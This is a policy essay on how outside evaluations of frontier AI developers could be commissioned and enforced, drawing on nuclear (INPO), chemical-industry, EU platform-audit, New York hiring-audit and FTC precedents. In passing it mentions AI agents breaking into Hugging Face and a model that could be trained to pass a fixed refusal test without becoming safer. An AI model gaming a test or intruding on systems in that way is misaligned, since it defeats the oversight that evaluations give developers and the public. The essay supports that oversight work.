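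Charnock and colleagues also propose supervising evaluators, keeping them physically away from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take off site. These measures protect secrets, but some have drawbacks. An employee may not tell an evaluator about a problem while a company escort is listening, so escorts should at least stay out of interviews.

Customer data is easier to protect, because evaluators rarely need to know who a customer is. A developer can remove names from transcripts or let evaluators test a monitor on artificial conversations. Bank examiners do sometimes need to read individual loan files, and federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose borrowers' names without permission. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share. But the Hugging Face investigators had trouble with unreliable AI analysis, so evaluators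 would need a way to check the summaries against the originals.

Developers are right to guard a model's weights closely, but an evaluator can study the model's internal activity on the developer's computers without taking a copy. On-site work may be safer than remote access because the developer controls the room, the devices and the network. Similarly, the nuclear regulation requires inspectors to go through the plant's security checks, but the plant can't use security as a general excuse to keep them out.

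Legal risk is the objection to access that contracts are least able to answer. Someone suing a developer could ask a court to order an evaluator to hand over its notes, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't necessarily prevent the order. The developer might also lose legal privilege over a lawyer's memo by voluntarily showing it to an evaluator. Its lawyers may therefore advise staff to show evaluators as little as possible.

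Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle legally compelled disclosure. For example, an evaluator could promise to warn the developer about a court demand so that the developer has time to contest it. Statutes can offer stronger protection. Under American law, a bank that gives privileged documents to its federal regulator doesn't lose the privilege against anyone else. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts.

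A similar law for AI could protect the evaluator's report and notes but leave the developer's original records available to the courts. If it protected those records too, a developer could make damaging evidence harder to obtain by showing it to an evaluator, and people harmed by its models might be unable to prove their case.

### One refused request under three sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator hears that engineers switched off a monitor for three days during a training run. The evaluator asks for the AI agents' logs from those days and an interview with the engineer responsible. The developer refuses both requests, saying that granting them would expose secret training methods. It routinely deletes such logs after 30 days.

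Under a contract like Transluce's, the evaluator could appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of its foundation's board. It could sue if the contract had promised those logs, but the agreements announced in 2026 mostly let the developer decide on extra requests. The evaluator could also publish the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. By then the developer might have deleted the logs, so the evaluator could negotiate a contract term beforehand that requires the developer to preserve disputed evidence, which would be a very small burden.

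Refusing access would be much riskier for the developer if evaluators had the rights of a British auditor, extended to AI records. The developer couldn't use trade secrecy as an excuse, and the engineer would have to answer the evaluator's questions and could go to prison for lying. The evaluator could seek an urgent court order for the logs, and would have to report any evidence that it needed but didn't get. However, the developer would still be the evaluator's client, and an evaluator that hoped to be hired again might choose not to go to court over three days of logs.

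An inspector with the NRC's powers could go to the engineer's desk the same afternoon and ask to see the logs. The inspector would have no contract to lose, and the developer would break the law by refusing. The regulator would still need a penalty it was willing to use. Tarullo describes how the OCC could originally close a bank that broke certain rules but had few milder options, and closure was often too drastic for a modest breach. Congress later let bank regulators order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, remove its officials and impose fines. An AI regulator that could only halt the whole training run might well let the developer keep the logs. If it could charge a large fine for each day of delay, it would probably get them before the 30 days ran out.

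## How well have reviews run by industry itself worked?

Federal inspectors review American nuclear plants, and so does the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the plants' owners founded and fund. The chemical industry set up its own program, Responsible Care, after a disaster in the 1980s. Companies take part in both by agreement, but INPO has a good reputation, while researchers have mostly found that Responsible Care did little to cut pollution.

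### How INPO reviews a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal ones, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's president answers to a board of mostly utility chief executives.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two on the report.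 It looked at maintenance, engineering and safety culture, and watched operators in simulator exercises. INPO now also monitors plants' data between visits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the assessments from the public, but once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. In 2011 about 40% of sites got a 1 and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites with a 1. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it to the others there in the meeting. A 5, which no site had received since the late 1980s, triggers a shutdown.

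The grades also affect what owners pay to insure against damage at their own sites. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly, can look at the grades each year and charges top-rated sites less. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. No owner had tried this by 2011. Federal rules require plant owners to carry such insurance, so INPO membership is not fully voluntary in practice.

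Each owner contributes to INPO's budget according to how many reactors it has, so no owner can bargain over the price of its own review. The budget was $99 million in 2010, which paid for about 400 staff at salaries comparable to the industry's. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response didn't satisfy INPO. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO called the plan seriously flawed, and several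 top executives lost their jobs.

People in the industry took this as proof of INPO's power. But by then INPO had been pressing the owner for more than two years, and the plant closed only when the government ordered it to.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

American nuclear plants improved after the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors ran about 60% of the time in the following year and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer.

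*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how INPO helped. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. Before Three Mile Island, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives had a strong reason to care how well their peers ran their plants, and INPO gave them a way to find out and act on what they learned.

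Interviews help explain how this pressure worked, but they can't show how much safer it made the plants. Every utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The accident also led to more government regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. Even NEI, the industry's own policy organization, gives INPO only part of the credit. Its report *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also lists the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent NRC, and the NRC's focus on the largest risks.

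Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, because owners can raise it by refueling faster. Research at MIT in 1998 concluded that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but it used a computer model of the industry, so the result depends on what the model assumed about INPO. INPO and the NRC were both reviewing the Davis-Besse plant while its reactor lid corroded.

INPO probably made nuclear plants safer, especially by spreading lessons from one plant to another, which federal rules do less well. But nobody has separated its effect from the NRC's.

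The distinction matters now because the NRC is cutting its own inspections. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has defended the cuts partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO's influence depends on a strict regulator behind it, the cuts could weaken that culture.

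INPO is also having trouble recruiting new companies. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen INPO's benefits and tend to regard it as more red tape. Today's frontier AI developers could have the same trouble getting the next company that catches up with them to join an agreement.

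### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Chemical companies launched the Responsible Care program in Canada the following year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and required all its members to take part. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

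The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement for continuing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

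King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members.

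That second finding is less certain. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test could draw only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the program.

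In several later estimates, membership in Responsible Care raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to their output, by 7% to 9%. But data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 suggest that the program made accidents at members' plants less likely. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

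### What happened when outsiders began to certify members

By 2002 the program was responding to criticism with a new management system and third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members had to be certified from 2005.

In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after the change. Because companies choose whether to join, they used a statistical method meant to remove the effect of that choice. They found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

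Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied the same question for accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, using data from 1,136 facilities over the same years. The average effect of certification was again statistically insignificant. This doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that the program itself reduced accidents, since certification might have added nothing to a program that was already working. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

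Outside reviewers sometimes help. In Gujarat, auditors measured the pollution itself, and plants cut it once the auditors reported their measurements honestly. The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, which a company can have without polluting less. An auditor who checks an AI developer against a vague safety framework could easily run into the same problem.

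### When companies keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) covers a much wider range of companies. It studies American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police themselves and report their own violations to the EPA, and examines which of those followed through.

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. These results are compatible because a company that promises reform to escape a particular penalty has less reason to continue once the danger passes, while regular inspections continue. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short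 and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

On this evidence, OpenAI's embedded assessments began in unpromising circumstances. OpenAI announced them after a serious incident, while California was suing it, and no American regulator routinely inspects frontier developers. OpenAI may still keep them, especially since its evaluators can complain publicly.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

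Four conditions seem to separate INPO from Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly; it could close plants across the country | Partly; companies shared a bad reputation | Partly; a rival may also gain customers |
| Members can punish or expel a poor performer | Yes, through grades, premiums and the threat to insurance | On paper; no expulsions | No |
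| A regulator stands in reserve | NRC can shut a plant | EPA enforced pollution law, but not the codes | European Commission can restrict a model; American powers are much weaker |
| Reviewers have run similar operations | Yes, including staff from other plants | No outside reviewers required | A few |

Two cases can't show which of these matters most, and the industries differed in other ways. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members and that regulation limited competition among them. There are even fewer frontier AI developers than there were nuclear utilities, which should make agreement easier, but the developers compete hard with one another.

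This competition weakens their shared interest in safety. A utility in Ohio gained nothing when a plant in Pennsylvania closed, because most utilities had their own territories. If a safety failure forced OpenAI to withdraw a model, many of its customers could switch to Anthropic or Google the same day. An AI disaster bad enough to threaten the whole industry would give developers a stronger reason to watch each other. INPO and Responsible Care were both created after disasters in their industries, but it would be much better not to wait for one in AI.

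Developers also have no body that can punish one of them. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't grade its members or send inspectors. METR's Frontier Risk Report came closer to INPO's method because METR wrote a private report on each of four companies, but any of the four could drop out without losing its insurance or anything else it needs to operate. A stricter industry body might also conflict with antitrust law, which King and Lenox cite as one reason the chemical association had little power over its members. The oil spill commission warned that oil companies would want assurances about antitrust too.

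The European Commission comes closest to a regulator that could step in when industry's own reviews fail, since it can order a dangerous model off the European market. Illinois can only fine a developer, and can't yet do so for a missing audit. A scheme agreed between developers and evaluators could still use these powers if its reviewers, like INPO, promised to tell officials about a serious problem that the company wouldn't fix. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, findings about internal-only models go to a board committee instead.

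A voluntary program can also give officials an excuse to do less. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged those risks.

Finding reviewers with operating experience may be the hardest condition to meet in AI. INPO can borrow an engineer from one utility to inspect another because utilities use similar technology and keep few secrets from each other. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies would be so open, and OpenAI is even less likely to let an engineer from Anthropic study its largest training run. Evaluators can hire developers' former employees, but they may still own shares in their old company. Evaluators would also need to pay them well, and matching industry salaries, as INPO does, would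 cost far more in AI.

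## What happens when the law orders an audit but the technology company hires the auditor?

Even when the law orders an audit, a company that hires its own auditor can look for a more lenient one, which a utility that dislikes its INPO grade can't do because there is only one INPO. Illinois will let frontier developers choose their auditors under SB 315, and three sets of rules for technology companies already work in much the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered outside assessments of companies' privacy practices, including Facebook's. In all three cases, the company controlled more than the choice of auditor.

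| Question | DSA, Article 37 | Local Law 144 | Facebook's 2012 FTC order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies? | European Commission, by naming the platform | Employer, in practice | FTC; the order named Facebook |
| How often? | At least once a year | Once a year | Every two years |
| Who picks the reviewer? | Platform | Employer | Facebook, with the approval of FTC staff |
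| What does the reviewer measure against? | The DSA, using the platform's own benchmarks | A fixed calculation with no pass mark | Facebook's own privacy program |
| Who sees the result? | Commission; the public gets a version without confidential material | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | FTC; the public got redacted copies |

### Europe's rules for auditing platforms

The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be audited at their own expense. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, excludes any firm that sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. The firm must also promise not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

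The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), make the platform responsible for checking that its auditor is independent. A firm that helped to moderate content or develop internal controls would have a conflict of interest, but the firm that audits the platform's financial accounts can also do the DSA audit. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube under the DSA and also audits the accounts of their parent companies, Meta and Alphabet.

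The rules give auditors more access than AI evaluators usually get. A platform must promptly give its auditor all the data the audit requires, including personal data, and open its systems, testing environments and premises. It must also make staff available and may not steer the auditor's methods. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY, which audited Facebook, said the platform placed no limits on the audit procedures. So a lack of access probably doesn't explain the weaknesses Holznagel found in that audit.

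For each duty, the auditor should reach a conclusion with "reasonable" assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. The conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why. Auditors have to test the platform's internal controls and analyze whether it complied, but they need to test its algorithms only when they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. Under the regulation, they should also base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor itself.

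### What the first two rounds concluded

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audit reports in late 2024, and 23 published reports a year later. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* notes that Temu and XNXX were missing from the second round.

Nineteen of the 23 received a negative overall opinion in the second round, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), though a single negative conclusion on an individual duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. The negative share of these individual conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, though it is one of the firms that conduct these audits.

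Auditors were toughest on concrete duties. In the second round, they reached a negative conclusion in 43% of reports on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health, they reached a negative conclusion in only 5% of reports and no conclusion in another 18%. They also reached no conclusion in 17% of cases on whether platforms had reduced those risks, and in 14% on whether platforms protected minors.

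*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how EY and KPMG examined the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. KPMG admitted that it couldn't establish whether TikTok's recommendations had responded properly to users' choices throughout the period. EY said it had confirmed with "reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but published no accuracy figure. The paper found that auditors tended to reach negative conclusions when they admitted the limits of their evidence, and positive ones when they made unsupported claims. The comparison covers only four reports from two firms, so this pattern could just be a difference between EY and KPMG.

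### Whose definition of compliance?

Someone has to interpret the DSA's vaguer words. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it imposes a 24-hour geographic block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly friendly to offenders. But EY had agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. It generally copied out the legal text, added Facebook's definition if there was one, and checked Facebook against the combined text. Holznagel couldn't find one case in which EY called a definition inadequate.

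The EU's Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. In its audit report on Facebook, EY took this to mean the user's stated age, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 30 would count as an adult. Meta had stopped showing any ads to users it identified as minors, which goes further than the law requires but doesn't protect children who lie about their age.

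Large platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Facebook did, but users had to keep reselecting it. Campaign groups complained about this, yet EY didn't mention it as a problem. Any user could have noticed the flaw, so EY hardly needed special access to find it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, in interim proceedings, ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed.

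EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance about how the platforms' algorithms were designed, operated or monitored. This is a very large exception, because recommendation algorithms are a major source of the risks the DSA is meant to reduce.

Auditors also interpret the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers disclose paid content. Auditors found all eight compliant, but they appeared to differ in what they thought the duty required and how rigorously they checked it. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

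Letting platforms set the audit standard probably did more damage than any other decision the DSA left to them. Auditors had a legal right to see almost anything, but they often only checked whether a platform met its own definition of compliance. The case for allowing this is that the duties were new, platforms differ a lot, and there were no agreed benchmarks. Solarova and colleagues accept that a rigid official standard could fit some platforms badly. Publishing the definitions also lets critics challenge them, as Holznagel has done. But this defense gets weaker as the Commission issues more guidance, such as its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Illinois's auditors will face a similar problem with developers' own safety frameworks.

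### When auditors declined to judge, and X found a new one

Auditors often gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round of audits, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. An industry group that both firms belong to had recommended this approach in many such cases, reasoning that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them (*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). Holznagel sees no basis in the DSA for skipping these duties and argues that an audit is especially useful where regulators suspect a breach.

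FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, ignored the industry group's advice. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on the management of systemic risks. In one instance, X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but couldn't produce the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law.

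X then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group, for the second audit. Albert recounts that BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG found no negative conclusions on individual duties in BDO's report, but BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and AliExpress also changed its auditor that year. Nobody has shown that X hired BDO to avoid criticism, but X could predict that BDO, as a member of the group, would probably stay silent on the most awkward questions. Gujarat prevented this kind of choice by assigning auditors at random.

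These gaps make it hard to say whether the Commission found problems the auditors had missed. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook's systems for reporting illegal content and appealing decisions broke the DSA, and that Facebook and TikTok gave researchers too little access to public data. EY and KPMG had declined to conclude on key provisions covering these matters in the first round, so on those provisions they neither cleared the companies nor found them in breach.

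By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the DSA and concluded three, according to KPMG. Two ended with binding commitments from the company. In the third, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, including its duties on the public archive of advertisements. The Commission's own regulation calls audits one source of information among several. That is a fair reason to accept an imperfect audit, but a weaker reason to accept that an auditor stops work because the Commission has started investigating.

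### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor each year to check the tool for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main calculation compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, women's ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 deserves further investigation. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

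In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The evidence doesn't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a program's résumé score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and references. Another employer using the same program doesn't need one if it gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. A job seeker can't see these weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's claim to be exempt.

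An employer with no published audit might not use a tool the law covers, might still be looking for an auditor, might have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't tell how many of the others broke the law.

Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. The researchers put the maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, but a bad ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later looked for every public audit report up to November 2024 and found only 44, covering 116 audits.

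The city did little to expose employers that wrongly claimed to be exempt. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and people rarely complain about software they don't know exists. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed the department's work up to June 2025. In December 2025 the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller also said the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

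The department had looked at 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, but could call them only potential breaches. The city has promised to do better, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. (DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

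Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, and that decision did the most damage. Better auditors or a tougher standard would have made no difference to an employer that had decided it didn't need an audit. In the law's defense, regulators commonly let companies judge whether a rule covers them, and an employer knows best how much weight it gives the software's score. Wright and colleagues also credit the law with creating a market for auditors and making some information public. The city could keep letting employers judge whether they are covered and still learn much more by requiring them to register any hiring software they use and explain any exemption they claim.

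Illinois should have less trouble with this because its audit requirement depends on computing power and revenue. A developer can't avoid the audit by changing how much it relies on its model, though outsiders may have to trust the developer's claim that an unreleased model falls below the threshold.

### PwC's assessment of Facebook

In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy practices every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

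PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy controls from February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that they were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' information. But Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) recounts that during that period, in late 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had sold users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment, says 87 million people were affected (EPIC, 2018).

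The app had collected the data in 2014, before the assessment period began, so PwC didn't miss the collection as it happened. But Facebook discovered the sale and responded to it during that period. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* reported that when the assessment became public in April 2018, it wasn't known whether Facebook had told PwC about the affair.

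MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC as saying it based its opinion on the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion". That means Facebook's managers described the program, and PwC assessed whether the controls in it worked. PwC's first assessment, for the 180 days to February 2013, used the same phrase. PwC ran tests, but redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how demanding they were.

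Suppose a company's privacy program requires staff to review every new app before it can request users' data, but has no control to check what developers do with the data afterwards. An assessor could check a hundred reviews, find them all in order, and truthfully report that the listed control worked. The assessor would have no reason to check whether a developer had sold the data.

Facebook's influence over the scope therefore seems to have done the most damage, since managers are unlikely to list a control they forgot to create. The company's freedom to choose PwC probably mattered less, because FTC staff had to approve the choice. In the FTC's defense, Facebook knew its own systems best, and a fixed list of controls would have gone out of date as its products changed. PwC had also promised only reasonable assurance, and no assessor can rule out every misuse of data.

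In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, after the FTC alleged that it had violated an earlier order. Facebook still hires the assessor, but the FTC can now remove the assessor as well as approve the choice. The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. It also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. The order forbids Facebook from misrepresenting facts to the assessor. Illinois could adopt the rule against relying primarily on managers' assertions and still let developers choose their auditors.

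In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor working under the new order had identified several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program, and it proposed tightening the order again. Meta disputed the FTC's case. The assessor was far more critical than PwC had been in 2017, when Facebook was still paying for the work. The new rules may not fully explain the difference, because Facebook had also come under much more scrutiny since then.

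## Should frontier AI reviews rest on law, agreement or a combination?

PwC's 2017 report on Facebook shows that a legal order doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Negotiated reviews can be thorough, as METR's three weeks inside Anthropic were, but a developer can always refuse one. Few people now defend relying on law alone or agreement alone. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make some outside reviews compulsory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large developers and safety advocates already support outside auditing. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many of the commissioning decisions should be set by law rather than by agreement.

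### The case for agreement

A developer and an evaluator can change a test in a week, while a legislature may need years to change a statute, and nobody has settled how to test AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators said the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results vary for more reasons when a test covers several AI systems acting together. Lawmakers who wrote a detailed test for chatbots in 2024 would probably have left out groups of agents, and agents broke into Hugging Face two years later. The Frontier Model Forum says the right mix of outside assessment depends on the model, how people will use it, and what expertise the developer already has.

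But a law can require a review without specifying the tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, says that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work, and he supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it leaves methods to the reviewers. Rapid AI progress is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but not to let a developer refuse a review altogether.

A fixed standard can also turn a review into a box-ticking exercise. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard that requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. A developer could train a model to pass without making it any safer in conversations unlike the test questions. Brundage and colleagues favor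 audits but also worry about box-ticking. They would let auditors choose their own measures and widen an audit's scope when a new problem emerges. A statute could give auditors that freedom, but a contract might not, since OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators are also narrow in scope.

The shortage of reviewers is a more serious problem for a mandate. According to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If a law required ten thorough audits next year, some developers would get auditors who were learning on the job. The law could also pull METR's researchers away from inventing better tests and into routine compliance work.

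Few people will train as AI auditors while every developer is free to stop hiring them. Illinois set its audit requirement to start about 18 months after the governor signed the law, which gives firms a reason to recruit. The European think tank interface wants governments to support new assessors through competitions and grants. The shortage of auditors therefore seems to justify starting late and covering only a few developers at first, but not relying on agreement forever.

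Finally, a developer may show more to a reviewer it trusts. An engineer who expects every remark to reach a prosecutor will probably talk to a lawyer first. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators who work inside a company learn the context of what they see and can more easily pursue unexpected findings. So far, evaluators have worked inside companies only with the developer's consent.

Evaluators need the trust of a developer's employees as well as its executives. Two of the three safety employees OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says all three violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni also said that former colleagues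 were afraid to speak, and if they are, OpenAI's evaluators will learn less from staff regardless of the terms of their contracts. Legal protection for employees who talk to reviewers could help more here than goodwill between the developer and the evaluator.

### The case for a mandate

Under a voluntary system, the developer with the most to hide can refuse to be reviewed. Hatheway objects to any safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge. Supporters of voluntary agreements can answer that customers, insurers and government buyers will press a company that refuses reviews. But a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers to apply that pressure, so a company could sell well-tested chatbots while its unreleased agents went largely unexamined.

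A developer that accepts a review can also lose time to a rival that refuses. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reviews take up staff time and may slow other work. If OpenAI held back a model for three weeks to fix what an evaluator found, Google could use those weeks to win OpenAI's customers. A law that covered both companies would remove most of this disadvantage, but a national law may not reach a developer abroad. A well-run embedded review might cause little delay in any case.

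The third argument is that after a bad report, a developer can end a negotiated arrangement or let it expire, and the evaluator has no right to return. One Redwood Research commenter on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* replies that Redwood isn't very dependent on official relationships with developers and would survive being shut out. That is reassuring about Redwood's willingness to criticize developers, but its survival wouldn't help anyone find the next weakness inside a company that had shut it out.

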